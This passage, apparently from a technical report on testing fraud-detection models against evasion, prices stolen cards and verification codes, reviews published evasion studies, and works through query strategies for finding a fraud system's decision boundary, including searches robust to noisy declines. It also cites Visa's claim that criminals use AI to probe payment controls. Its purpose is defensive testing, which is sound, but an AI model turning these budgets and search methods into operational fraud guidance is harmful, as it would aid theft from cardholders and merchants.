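The best recent evidence on account prices is the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, which describes an index of what sellers charge for SMS verification, where a platform texts a code to a phone number before opening an account. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan. The global average was $0.08 for Shopify, $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

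A working account costs more than the list price because some verification codes fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If both charged the US average, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first and at most $0.29 from the second. Some platforms also ban the internet address used for a failed registration, so the fraudster may need a new one.

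These prices need a date because they change. In the month before national elections, the price of WhatsApp verifications rose by 15% on average and that of Telegram verifications by 12%. Russian numbers cost $0.08 during the study, but by September 2025 sellers had suspended sales of them because of a new law.

The index also covers only new accounts. A fraud model may rate an account with years of ordinary purchases as much less risky, and the fraudster would presumably pay more for one. A tester who uses the 26-cent figure should therefore give the simulated attacker accounts with no history.

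The evidence on the supply of stolen cards is better than the evidence on their price. Recorded Future counted more than 142 million card records for sale on criminal marketplaces in 2025, 19% fewer than in 2024. Criminals made about as many available for free, 26% more than in 2024, though many of these lacked the name and address needed to pay online. The $20 price that Kireev and colleagues used comes from a study published in 2023, so it is only a starting point for estimating the current price.

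The free records put the lower bound on the price of a card number at zero, but a free number may not be usable. If one free record in 200 is usable and checking each record costs a cent, a usable card costs $2. The upper bound could be the earlier figure of $40, which assumes that cards sell for $20 and half of them don't work. A tester can calculate the budget at both prices to see whether the conclusion changes.

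### Finding what runs out first

A hypothetical fraudster has 30 working cards, 10 devices, 50 shop accounts and two weeks. This table reuses the card and device limits from above, and its other numbers are invented.

| Item | Supply | Used by an accepted payment | Used by a flagged payment | Queries possible if half are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 30 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 80 |
| Devices | 10 | 0 | 1/5 | 100 |
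| Accounts | 50 | 0 | 1/3 | 300 |
| Days | 14 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 140 |

The last column is the supply divided by the average of the two usage figures. For cards the average is 3/8, and 30 ÷ (3/8) is 80. Cards run out first, so the budget is 80 queries, at most 40 of them flagged, using 30 cards, 8 devices and 14 accounts over 8 days.

The total number of queries depends on how the attacker searches. An attacker whose queries are all flagged runs out of devices after 50, while one who has only one in five flagged can continue until the cards run out at 100. A tester who reports "a budget of 80 queries" without the limit on flagged queries would overstate the first attacker's budget and understate the second's.

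Identifying the scarcest item also shows which prices matter. Fourteen accounts at $1.24 cost about $17, while thirty cards at $20 cost $600. A shop that doubled the price of phone verification would add $17 to the fraudster's costs and leave the budget at 80 queries.

### How much searching is worth paying for

Making all 80 queries would use up every card the fraudster could steal with, so a rational attacker stops searching earlier.

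This example uses the gain of $150, the failure cost of $15 and the $2 cost of trying. It assumes that the system accepts 40% of this fraudster's attempts without any search and 90% after a successful search, and that each remaining card can be used for one serious attempt. Without searching, each attempt is worth $49 on average, so thirty attempts bring in $1,470. After a successful search, each attempt is worth $131.50 on average.

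A search of 48 queries uses 18 cards and costs $96. The other 12 cards then bring in $1,578, which leaves $1,482 after the cost of the search, $12 more than the fraudster would make without searching. Using one more card would make searching less profitable than not searching. The economic budget is therefore 48 queries, 24 of them flagged, even though the cards would allow 80. This is an upper limit, because a real search may fail.

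### One fraud or a whole campaign

By the same arithmetic, a fraudster with three cards has a budget of 2 queries, and one with 300 cards has a budget of 480 if devices and time scale accordingly. The larger search is worthwhile because its result can be used on all 120 remaining cards, which works out to four queries per fraud.

A tester must therefore state whether a budget applies to each fraud or to the whole campaign. Giving each of the 120 frauds its own 480 queries would require 57,600 queries and 21,600 cards, which is 72 times as many cards as the fraudster owns.

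Laboratory tests normally set the budget per item. Debenedetti and colleagues allow up to 1,000 flagged queries for each image and use 500 images in most of their tests. An attacker who used the full allowance would need about 71,000 accounts at seven violations each. A per-item budget is a reasonable way to compare two attacks, since both get the same allowance on the same images, but it doesn't describe anything one attacker could do.

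The case for a campaign budget is that fraudsters reuse their tools and knowledge. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) describes criminals building botnets, false identities and AI tools that serve several kinds of attack. A fraudster who learns that a shop declines purchases above €300 from new devices can use that knowledge with the next card.

How far the lesson carries over is less certain, because a limit found on one card may be wrong for another whose owner spends differently. Any lesson also expires when the bank retrains its model or changes a rule. If what the attacker learns depends almost entirely on the individual card, a budget per fraud is more accurate, and at these prices it will be tiny. When the tester doesn't know, it makes sense to run the simulation with a budget per fraud and again with a budget for the whole campaign. In the campaign version,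 the simulated attacker must remember earlier verdicts, and used-up cards and devices must remain unavailable for later frauds.

### Card testing, the closest observed case

Criminals already run large-scale query campaigns to check stolen or guessed card details. Visa calls this enumeration. Investing News Network's *Visa Report* (2026), which carries a Visa Canada release, defines it as systematically testing details such as card numbers and security codes to find valid accounts. Enumeration is often the first stage of a larger fraud.

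Card testers behave much as a budget model would predict. When a shop limits how many cards one visitor can try, they test at more shops. Visa describes attacks spread over merchants around the world, with too few tests at each to trigger ordinary rate limits. In one newer method, criminals add card numbers to the payment wallets of customer accounts at large online shops and watch for signs that the numbers are valid.

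Recorded Future identified more than 1,350 merchants that criminals used for card testing in 2025, 94% of which hadn't appeared in its data before. It also saw more than 27 million card records pass through testing services on the messaging app Telegram. Some of those tests may have gone through other merchants, but if these had handled all 27 million, each would have seen about 55 a day, which would be easy to miss at a busy shop.

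The people who hold these cards seem able to wait a long time before using them. In two large releases of stolen card data, Visa linked 85% to 93% of the accounts to enumeration attacks at least 12 months earlier. Someone who has just stolen a physical card can't wait that long, so the limit on days should depend on which kind of fraudster the tester is modelling.

Losses have fallen even as testing has increased. In Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), losses tied to enumeration were 16% lower in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier, while Visa blocked 13% more separate attacks. The next report covers January to June 2026. According to Visa's November 2026 announcement, published by Nairametrics (2026), enumeration volume rose 35% in a year while related losses fell 21.4%. Visa also blocked three times as many enumeration transactions as in the previous six months.

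Together, those changes mean losses per unit of testing fell by about 42%. Visa attributes part of the fall to its blocking, which is plausible, but the ratio would also fall if criminals were testing more worthless numbers, which is easy when software generates them. The delay between testing and fraud also affects the ratio. If many cards sit unused for a year after testing, the losses in early 2026 come partly from tests in 2025, and some losses from the 2026 tests haven't happened yet.

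The global figure also combines regions with different trends. Investing News Network reports that Canada's rate of enumeration fraud fell 28.8% in the first quarter of 2026, while the money lost rose 11.7%. Canada and Europe were the only regions in Visa's report where the rate fell and losses rose.

A card tester mostly wants to know whether a card is valid, and usually needs only one answer per card. Someone mapping a fraud model's decision boundary needs cards already known to work, and has to vary the amount, the device or the shop to see which change turns a decline into an approval. The 27 million tests therefore don't show how many queries someone mapping the boundary could afford. They are better evidence that criminals can automate queries and spread them out, and that working cards may cost less than the marketplaces charge.

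Criminals, too, appear to test fraud controls. Visa says in an announcement in Nairametrics that criminals now use AI to test payment controls, though it gives no count, and warns that AI agents could do this continuously. Such automation would reduce the labour in each attempt but wouldn't supply more cards. Cutting the $2 attempt cost to zero would leave the economic budget of the fraudster with thirty cards at 48 queries.

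## Fixing what the attacker can change, know and observe

The fraudster with thirty cards has a budget of 48 queries. How useful those queries are depends on what the fraudster can change in a payment, knows about the card and its owner, and sees after each attempt. Published tests differ so much on these points that their evasion rates range from almost zero to 100%, sometimes on the same dataset.

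### Who sets each feature

A tester can start by going through the model's features and asking whether the attacker can set each one, and whether the attacker knows its value. For a thief who has bought a card number online, the answers might look like this:

| Feature | Can the thief set it? | Does the thief know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, time, shop | Yes | Yes |
| Device, internet address | Yes, while supplies last | Yes |
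| Card brand, issuing bank | Only by using another card | Yes |
| Attempts on the card in the last hour | Can only add to them | Knows only the thief's own |
| Owner's average spending | Barely | No |
| Shop's recent fraud rate | Barely | No |
| Risk score from an outside company | No | No |

What the attacker can change, know and observe depends on the type of fraud. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who has put malware on a bank customer's device. This attacker can read a month of the victim's transfers, 18 on average, and so knows what the victim usually spends. The internet address also looks normal if the malware hijacks a transfer on the victim's own device, but not if the attacker steals the password and logs in from elsewhere. A tester who models both schemes therefore has to sort the features separately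 for each.

For some features, it is hard to tell whether an attacker can change them. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) attacked a model that screens loan applications, and assumed that applicants couldn't alter four of its 20 features, including age and credit history. One of their successful evasions changed only the status of the applicant's checking account, which cut the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. An applicant could do this only if the lender accepts the stated status without checking the account. The tester therefore needs to know where each value comes from, which can't be determined from the column name alone.

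### Rules that bind features together

Changing one feature often forces a change in another. The feasible set leaves out any combination that no real payment could have.

The simplest rules apply to a single field. Cartella and colleagues round whole-number fields, raise negative amounts to zero and ensure that each payment has exactly one value per category. Before these corrections, 87% of the values that the HopSkipJump attack produced were unrealistic.

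Other rules tie several fields together. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) worked with card payments at Feedzai. When their simulated fraudster switches cards, all the new card's features come from another card in the data, because details such as the issuer and the security-code result go together. Latitude and longitude also change as a pair, and only to places where the dataset has enough payments, because an attack could otherwise place the buyer in the sea.

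Some dependencies between features are only tendencies. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) uses regression models to predict the value of a dependent feature after the attacker changes the features that influence it. This makes altered records look more natural, but a tester should keep such tendencies separate from hard rules. A €900 order on a card normally used for €20 purchases is unusual, but a fraudster can still submit it. If the tester removes unusual payments from the feasible set, the measured evasion rate may be too low.

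### Why trying again changes the payment

Suppose a cardholder made 18 payments in the past month, averaging €40, and none of them today. A thief tries to spend €300, fails, and sends exactly the same payment twice more within the hour. If the system records declined attempts, three of its aggregated features might read:

| Attempt | Attempts in the last hour | Total attempted today | Amount ÷ average of earlier attempts |
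|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | €300 | 7.5 |
| Second | 2 | €600 | 5.6 |
| Third | 3 | €900 | 4.5 |

The model receives a different input each time, although the thief has changed nothing. The first two features look more suspicious with every attempt, but the third looks less suspicious because the declined payments have raised the card's average. The model determines which effect is stronger, so a retry could in principle help the thief. If the system records only approved payments, all three rows are identical.

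A test that freezes these features at their original values usually overstates the attacker's success, because a burst of retries doesn't change them. The tester has to change the raw payment, add it to the history and compute the features again. In a simple example from Melo and colleagues, a card's total for the past hour is 1,200, and reducing the current payment from 100 to 50 lowers the total to 1,150. The total is harder to recalculate when the payment moves to another time, because different earlier payments then fall within the hour. Melo and colleagues estimate some of these changes with auxiliary models to save computing time, and drop the features they can't estimate well.

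Working backwards from features to payments is much harder. An attack designed for images might find that the model would approve the payment if the card's payment count for the past 24 hours were 12 instead of 5. The fraudster would then have to make seven more payments in that window, and each would change other features. Carminati and colleagues point out that often no real transaction matches the features such an attack produces.

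Their own attacker changes only the amount and time of a transfer. It considers times just after one of the victim's earlier transfers, and times just after that transfer drops out of a window of an hour, a day, a week or 30 days. Counts and totals change at those points, so the attacker doesn't have to try every minute of the month.

A new card changes the history more drastically. In the tests by Melo and colleagues, resetting or switching the card was very effective, because features such as the number of recent payments on the card return to their base values. With 500 random tries per fraud, the attack's success rate rose from about 20% to about 80% as the attacker was allowed more expensive changes. On their cost scale, where making every possible change costs 100, a new internet address costs 3 and a complete card switch costs 49. They based these figures on interviews with fraud experts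 but call them illustrative.

Some newer detectors don't use a fixed list of aggregated features. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the payment company Ant International has used for small merchants since June 2026. The model reads the list of past payments directly, and each card or device keeps the same code throughout, so a switch to another one is visible. To test a model like this, the simulation has to produce the whole sequence of attempts.

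### What comes back after a query

Fraudsters at a checkout see only a few kinds of response, and most of them have more than one possible cause.

| Response | Possible causes | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The payment passed, or the system will score or review it later | Seconds |
| Decline | The fraud model, a fixed rule, or an empty or dead card | Seconds |
| Challenge | A middling risk score, or a bank that challenges everyone | Seconds |
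| Silence | An analyst is holding the order | Hours or days |
| Later block | A score computed after the payment, or a report from the owner | Minutes to weeks |

The noise can be substantial. Suppose the fraud system declines half of a fraudster's attempts and, independently, 20% of the cards are dead. Then 60% of attempts fail, and the fraud system would have accepted one in six of those. Retrying the same card doesn't reveal which ones, because a dead card will fail again, so the fraudster has to try another card to find out.

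Delays matter because many fraudsters retry quickly. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) examines real payment histories, including 361 cases in which a user adjusted something after feedback such as a rejection. The median gap was 4.8 minutes, and 95.6% of the users stayed with the same merchant. In one example, the fraudster changed the card after the first rejection but kept the same device and internet address. After the second rejection, the fraudster changed both the card and the device. The third attempt succeeded, 120 seconds after the first.

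A block that arrives the next day can't influence someone working at this speed. But the 361 cases come from a cluster dominated by evasion, so they represent one style of fraud. Among 916 cases elsewhere in the data, the median gap was 22.8 hours. A simulation should deliver each response after a realistic delay, so that the attacker has to choose any earlier attempts without seeing it.

The defender also gets information late. Han and colleagues note that chargebacks, the refunds that follow a disputed payment, can arrive months afterwards. A test that lets the model learn from each fraud immediately will make the defence look quicker than it is.

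### How these choices shaped published results

Carminati and colleagues tested six detectors on real transfers from a banking group. The bank's data contained only legitimate transfers, so they added artificial frauds designed with the bank's experts. Each detector flagged the 1% of transfers it ranked most suspicious. The attacker planned 5, 10 or 20 frauds per victim, with larger amounts when there were fewer frauds. The attacker checked each planned fraud with a surrogate, a model trained to imitate the bank's detector, and submitted only those that the surrogate accepted. The attacker made no test queries to the bank's detector.

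The black-box attacker trained the surrogate on the bank's transfers from 2012–13, while the target used those from 2014–15. A second black-box attacker had the target's own training data. The grey-box attacker had the 2012–13 data but knew how the bank computed its features.

| Detector | Frauds caught in validation | Evasion, black-box | Evasion, black-box with the bank's data | Evasion, grey-box |
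|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 60–63% | 57–59% | 52–65% |
| XGBoost | 94% | 80–87% | 76–83% | 73–93% |
| Part-unsupervised hybrid | 90% | 54–84% | 45–78% | 64–90% |
| Neural network | 87% | 85–89% | 87–89% | 85–93% |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| The bank's own system | 12% | 75–95% | 75–94% | Not tested |

The study's abstract gives the range as 60% to 100%, but the full results go down to 45%. The high figures for the last two detectors are weak evidence of how well the attack works, because these detectors missed most of the artificial frauds in validation, when nobody was trying to evade them. The random forest is a better test because it caught 96% of frauds in validation. It missed about 60% of the attacker's frauds.

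Carminati and colleagues conclude that extra knowledge helps an attacker little unless the attacker knows everything. This holds for the attackers they compared, but even the weakest had half a million transfers from the same bank and a month of each victim's history. The study doesn't show how well a thief who knows far less, such as one with only a card number, would do.

The white-box attacker, who used an exact copy of the detector, evaded it 100% of the time by holding back every fraud that the copy flagged. Against the random forest, with five €15,000 frauds planned per victim, this attacker submitted 32% of the frauds and stole €7.7 million. The black-box attacker submitted 70% and stole €8.1 million, despite an evasion rate of only 62%. However, the bank detected the black-box attack on 68% of victims and detected none of the white-box attacks. An evasion rate can't be interpreted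 without knowing how many frauds the attacker held back.

In the loan test by Cartella and colleagues, correcting the decision threshold raised the success rate of three attacks from 0% to 100%. The attacks came from a standard software library and had no stated query limit. The library's default rejection threshold was 0.5, but this model rejected anything scoring above 0.192. The attacks therefore stopped once an application scored below 0.5, while its score was still too high to be accepted. With the correct threshold, the success rate stayed at 100% even when the researchers added the rules about valid values and fixed features.

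Cartella and colleagues then attacked a fraud detection system in production, whose details they keep confidential. They built 44 altered frauds with a surrogate and submitted them. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original fraud but accepted only 6 of the 44 (13.6%). The sample is small, but this test is much closer to a real attack than the loan test, and its success rate is much lower.

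Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Attack-Based Security Evaluation Framework for Credit Card Fraud Detection Models*, attacked eight models on two real datasets. Their black-box attacker builds a surrogate with semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The six models trained on labelled frauds largely lost their ability to detect fraud. The two unsupervised models, which learn without fraud labels, were less affected. This may be because they flag unusual payments rather than known kinds of fraud, so a surrogate trained on labels would imitate them less accurately. The smaller drop doesn't necessarily make them the better choice, since a model that catches few frauds before an attack can't lose much detection during one.

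These three tests, from 2020 to 2023, show how much the assumptions matter, but not how today's systems would perform.

*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a public dataset of 284,807 card payments made over two days in 2013. With full access to a logistic regression model, the researchers cut the share of frauds it caught from 92% to 56%. They then gave 36 of the successful evasions to a random forest, which missed 34 of them (94%).

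No fraudster could carry out this attack. The dataset's publishers hid the original features by blending them into 28 unnamed columns. The attack shifts every one of those columns by 2.2, and nobody knows what payment, if any, would produce the resulting values. The 94% is easy to misread too, because the 34 frauds that also evaded the random forest are about 38% of the roughly 90 in the test data that logistic regression had detected.

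Shifting 30 features at once might also fool a model by accident. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which uses network traffic data, checks for this by making random changes of the same maximum size. In one test against XGBoost, the designed attack succeeded 64.7% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random changes. For another model, random changes did almost as well as the attack once the size limit was large. A tester can run the same control for fraud by having a simulated attacker make random feasible changes within the same budget.

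### When to enforce the rules

FraudBench, the August 2026 benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, tests what happens when only the treatment of the rules changes. The dataset, the model, the attack and the limit on changes stay the same across four versions:

- In version A, the attack can produce any record, possible or not.
- Version B runs the same attack and then discards records that break a rule.
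- Version C1 repairs the record after every step of the attack.
- Version C2 makes the same repairs and also blocks changes to features that the attacker can't set.

The main attack has full access to a neural network. It takes ten small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error. The table shows the number of records that changed the network's prediction and satisfied all the rules, averaged over three runs.

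| Dataset | B: filter afterwards | C1: repair each step | C2: repair and block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The loan result comes mostly from one formula. The monthly instalment depends on the amount borrowed L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

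instalment = L·r(1 + r)^t ÷ ((1 + r)^t − 1)

A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. Suppose the attack lowers the loan to $9,000 and the instalment to $310. The correct instalment would be $298.93, so the filter rejects the record, even if the model would have approved a $9,000 loan with the correct instalment. An attack that changes these fields independently will almost never satisfy the instalment formula by chance. C1 replaces the instalment with the correct figure after each step, so the next step starts from a loan that could exist.

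The attack did better on loans in C2 than in C1, even though it could change fewer features. The published rates suggest that it produced more valid records rather than fooling the model more often. In C1, 73.2% of the changed predictions came from valid records, which implies about 2,830 changed predictions in total. C2 had almost exactly the same total, but all of its records were valid. Blocking features presumably stopped the attack from altering ones such as the number of open credit accounts, which can't exceed the total number of accounts. The C1 repair enforced the instalment formula but not every other rule.

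On IEEE-CIS, the rule that mattered was that a categorical feature can have only one value. The unrestricted attack produced payments that were partly Visa and partly Mastercard, and the repair restored a single card type. Blocking changes to features that the attacker couldn't set then removed most of the remaining evasions, because the model relied heavily on those features.

FraudBench's distance limit forbids switching categories such as card type, so its 4.3 evasions on IEEE-CIS don't show that the dataset's frauds are hard to disguise. With $30 to spend, the attacker of Kireev and colleagues evaded detection on the same dataset 57% of the time by making such switches. The two studies also used different models and test samples, but the limit alone would prevent FraudBench from finding these evasions.

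FraudBench counts any changed prediction, so its loan figure of 2,832.3 may include good loans that the attack turned into predicted defaults, which no applicant would want. A fraud test should count only frauds that go from rejected to accepted. FraudBench also treats its data as static, so a second attempt doesn't change the history.

Filtering can change which model looks best. Zeng and colleagues also ran a black-box attack against three types of model and measured how well each ranked bad cases above good ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network scored highest against the unrestricted attack (0.109) and XGBoost lowest (0.037). After filtering, XGBoost scored highest (0.548) and the neural network lowest (0.432). The neural network had scored 0.433 with no attack, so the researchers could learn almost nothing about its resistance from the filtered test.

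Under the C2 rules, attacks lowered the neural network's score on the same measure from 0.308 to 0.105 on loans. Adversarial training raised the score under attack to 0.316, while clipping extreme values left it at 0.105. Adversarial training also helped on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, though by less.

### Surrogates and the queries they save

*FRAUD-RLA*, by Lunghi and colleagues, stresses that every query a fraudster makes is already an attack. A fraudster with a surrogate model can get around this by trying thousands of payments on the surrogate and submitting only the most promising. Itzhakev and colleagues describe each finished attack as requiring a single query to the target.

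The number of queries the attacker makes depends on where the surrogate's training data comes from. If the attacker trains it on leaked or purchased records with fraud labels, the offline work requires no queries to the target. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes another method, in which the attacker queries the target many times and trains the surrogate on its answers, so each answer counts as a full query. The thirty-card fraudster would have only 48 answers to learn from, which is very few for a model with dozens of features.

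Good data is hard for an attacker to get. Carminati and colleagues say that banks rarely release theirs, and that access to such data is the hardest of their assumptions to meet. *FRAUDability* (2023) gives its attacker substitute data, but also assumes that the attacker knows the detector's features and type of learning algorithm. Cartella and colleagues assume access to the training data itself, which amounts to assuming a serious leak.

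Even when the attacker has good data, attacks that succeed on the surrogate often fail on the target. Carminati and colleagues tested their own neural network with three attacks of the kind used on images, letting the attacks alter aggregated features directly. Two succeeded at least 98% of the time, but only 16.1% of the resulting frauds also evaded a random forest trained on the same data. The third succeeded 12% of the time, and its transfer rate was 9.3%. Fok and colleagues got a transfer rate of 94% in a similar arrangement, so sharing training data doesn't by itself determine how well attacks transfer.

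*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) also finds large variation. It tests foundation models for tables, which are pretrained on many datasets and can make predictions from a set of labelled examples. On one dataset, attacks built on one of these models left XGBoost with 56.7% accuracy, which made that model one of the best surrogates in the comparison. Such models may make surrogates easier to build, but the attacker still has to find the labelled examples.

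A tester should check how well a surrogate matches the target on frauds, and especially on payments near the decision boundary, because overall agreement can be misleading when flags are rare. Han and colleagues report that Ant International's system intervenes on 0.5% of payments, so a useless surrogate that approves everything would agree with it 99.5% of the time. That is higher than the 98–99% agreement in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, though this isn't evidence that the study's surrogates are poor.

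A low transfer rate can still be profitable. At the prices used earlier, where break-even is 10.3%, a fraudster with the 13.6% acceptance rate from the production test earns about $5.50 per attempt. If the data for the surrogate cost $2,000, the fraudster would need about 364 attempts to recover the money. Thirty cards are too few for that, but the expense may be worthwhile for a gang with thousands.

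For any attack that uses a surrogate model, the tester should record how many labels came from the target, how many finished frauds the attacker submitted, and the price of any outside data. The labels and submitted frauds count towards the query budget, and the price of the data belongs in the attacker's costs.

### Assumptions a report must state

The examples in the last column describe a possible test with the thirty-card fraudster.

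| Assumption | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Features the attacker sets | Allowed values and supply | Amount up to €400, 30 cards, 10 devices |
| Attacker's knowledge | Cardholder history, features, rules, type of model | Own attempts only |
| Rules between features | The rules, and when the test enforces them | All card details change together, enforced at every step |
| Payment history | Whether declined attempts count, and when features update | All attempts count, updated after each one |
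| Starting frauds | How many the system declined before any disguise | 500 tried, 430 declined, only those 430 used |
| Responses | What the attacker sees after each query | Approval, decline or challenge, never a score |
| Delay and noise | When responses arrive, and what else causes a decline | Later blocks after one day, 10% of cards dead |
| Outside data | Source, age, labels and price | None |
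| Surrogate | Labels taken from the target, and agreement on frauds | None |
| Query budget | Total and flagged, per fraud or per campaign | 48 in total, at most 24 flagged, for the whole campaign |
| Limit on changes | In money or as a distance | $30 of disguise per fraud |
| Frauds held back | How many the attacker planned but didn't submit | 12 planned, 3 held back |
| Random control | Result of random feasible changes at the same budget | Same 48 queries, chosen at random |

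## Simulating an attacker who locates the boundary before striking

After settling these assumptions, a tester still needs a rule for how the simulated attacker chooses each query. The simplest attacker to model finds the decision boundary before committing the fraud.

### One unknown limit

Suppose a shop's fraud system accepts payments from a new device up to a fixed limit, which is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000. The fraudster sees only whether each payment goes through. A query costs $0.10 and a flagged query costs $15 more. (Accepted payments may also earn money, which the next section takes into account.)

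The fraudster could repeatedly halve the range, trying $500 first and then $250 or $750 depending on the verdict. This takes 10 queries, because 2¹⁰ is just over 1,000, and the system flags about half of them. The fraudster could instead start at $1 and go up a dollar at a time until a payment fails, which takes about 500 queries on average but triggers only one flag. A third option is to go up in steps of $32 until a payment fails, return to the last accepted amount, and continue in steps of $1.

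| Search | Queries on average | Flagged queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | 5 on average | $76 |
| Steps of $100, $10, then $1 | 16 | At most 3 | $47 |
| Steps of $32, then $1 | 32 | At most 2 | $33 |
| Steps of $1 | 500 | 1 | $65 |

Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this is the egg-dropping puzzle, with flagged queries in place of broken eggs. The puzzle is to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when only a few eggs are available.

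All four searches follow the same pattern. With N possible limits and k stages, each stage divides the remaining range into b = N^(1/k) parts and tests them from the bottom until a payment fails. The last part needs no test, because the limit must be there if everything below it passed. Averaging over the possible limits gives

queries = k·((b + 1)/2 − 1/b)

flagged queries = k·(1 − 1/b)

Halving is the case with ten stages of two parts each. More stages mean fewer queries but more flags, so the best number of stages depends on how much a flag costs relative to a query. Two stages are cheaper than one if a flag costs less than about 500 times as much as a query, and three are cheaper than two if it costs less than about 21 times as much. At the earlier prices of $2 per query and $15 per flag, the three-stage search is the cheapest in the table at $77.

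A better search method could save only a little more. Finding one of 1,000 equally likely limits takes about 10 bits of information, where a bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. When a query costs either $0.10 or $15, it can yield at most about 0.36 bits per dollar, so any method must cost at least about $28 on average.

A rational attacker may not want the exact limit. After the $32 steps, the fraudster knows an amount that passes and is about $16 below the limit on average. The second stage costs about $16.60 and adds about $16 to each later payment, so it's worth doing only if the fraudster will make at least two more payments.

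### When verdicts are random

These searches work only if a decline means the amount was too high. Suppose that 20% of payments below the limit fail at random for unrelated reasons, and that each of these failures also costs $15. Halving then finds the right limit only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰, since half the queries are below the limit and a fifth of those fail). The two-stage search succeeds about 2.5% of the time, because it depends on long runs of accepted payments. A fraudster going up from $1 typically gets a false decline after about five payments.

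The fraudster can guard against false declines by repeating each declined payment on a fresh card. If the fraudster treats a decline as real only after three in a row, halving finds the limit about 96% of the time and costs roughly $246. The two-stage search tests more amounts below the limit, so it meets more false declines. It needs four in a row to reach 95% and costs about $235. Noise reduces its saving over halving from more than half to about 4%. Weighing all the verdicts together, instead of repeating each query separately, would lower both costs.

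The two-stage search with repeats uses about 46 queries, 15 of them declined. The thirty-card fraudster has 48 queries, of which at most 24 can be flagged, and can therefore expect to find about one limit under this much noise.

### Many features: linear classifiers

With several features, the attacker wants the accepted version that costs least to produce. Lowd and Meek studied this problem for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and flag any input whose total exceeds a threshold. The cost of changing the original input x into x′ is

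c(x, x′) = a₁·|x₁ − x′₁| + … + a_D·|x_D − x′_D|

where D is the number of features and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit.

For features that can take any numerical value, they proved that an attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest possible cost, for any ε above zero. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved, which means roughly like D or D² and not like 2^D. The method has three steps:

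1. Start with a flagged input and change one feature at a time to match an accepted input, until the verdict changes. This takes at most D queries and yields a feature that matters.
2. Move to a point just beside the boundary. Change each of the other features in turn until the verdict changes again, which shows how much weight each one has.
3. Go back to the original fraud and change only the feature that lowers the score most per dollar.

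The last step works because, with a linear classifier and additive costs, combining changes is never cheaper than making only the most cost-effective one. In the earlier two-feature example, a €400 payment from a new device passes if the fraudster reduces the payment by €101 or waits eleven days. If each day of waiting costs €5, waiting eleven days costs €55, while waiting five days and reducing the payment by €51 costs €76.

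Yes-or-no features are harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so an efficient general method almost certainly doesn't exist. But if every change costs the same, an attacker who doesn't know which features matter can still find an accepted version at no more than twice the lowest cost, using a polynomial number of queries. The attacker starts from an accepted input and keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the result still passes.

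Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version of this method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker could add or remove words from a list of 1,000 or 23,000. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000 depending on the filter and the list, and the worst case took about 6.5 million. The disguised messages had median costs within 17% of the minimum. These figures exclude the 16% to 28% of runs in which the attacker never found a first feature that mattered. Even 9,000 queries is nearly 190 times the thirty-card fraudster's query budget, although Lowd and Meek note that knowledge of the field can reduce the number considerably.

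### Convex regions

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the results to classifiers whose flagged or accepted region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Both regions are convex in a linear classifier. The two-feature example with its €1,000 ceiling has a convex accepted region, since an accepted payment has to be below both the sloping line and the ceiling.

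The search is easiest when the flagged region is convex. If costs add up across features, the versions of a fraud that cost at most C to produce form a diamond around the original. The diamond has two corners for each feature, reached by spending all of C on changing that feature in one direction or the other. If the system flags every corner, convexity means it also flags everything between them, so no evasion costs C or less. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has an evasion that costs C. Either way, the attacker can narrow the range for the lowest evasion cost and repeat the test with a new C.

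Let C⁻ be the cost of a version known to pass and C⁺ a cost known to be too low. The number of rounds needed to get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum is

L = log₂(log₂(C⁻/C⁺) ÷ log₂(1 + ε)), rounded up

and the whole search takes at most 2D·L queries. For 20 features, a cost somewhere between $1 and $1,000 and a tolerance of 10%, L is 7 and the limit is 280 queries. No method can guarantee success in fewer than D or L queries, whichever is larger, which is 20 here. A budget of 48 lies between the two, so the theorems don't settle whether the thirty-card fraudster could succeed.

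Nelson and colleagues also give a version that follows one direction for several steps before checking the others. Its query count grows like L + √L·D, compared with L·D for Lowd and Meek's method on linear classifiers, so it saves queries only when L is large. The exact bound in the shorter paper, *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), gives 287 queries for the example, slightly more than the simple search.

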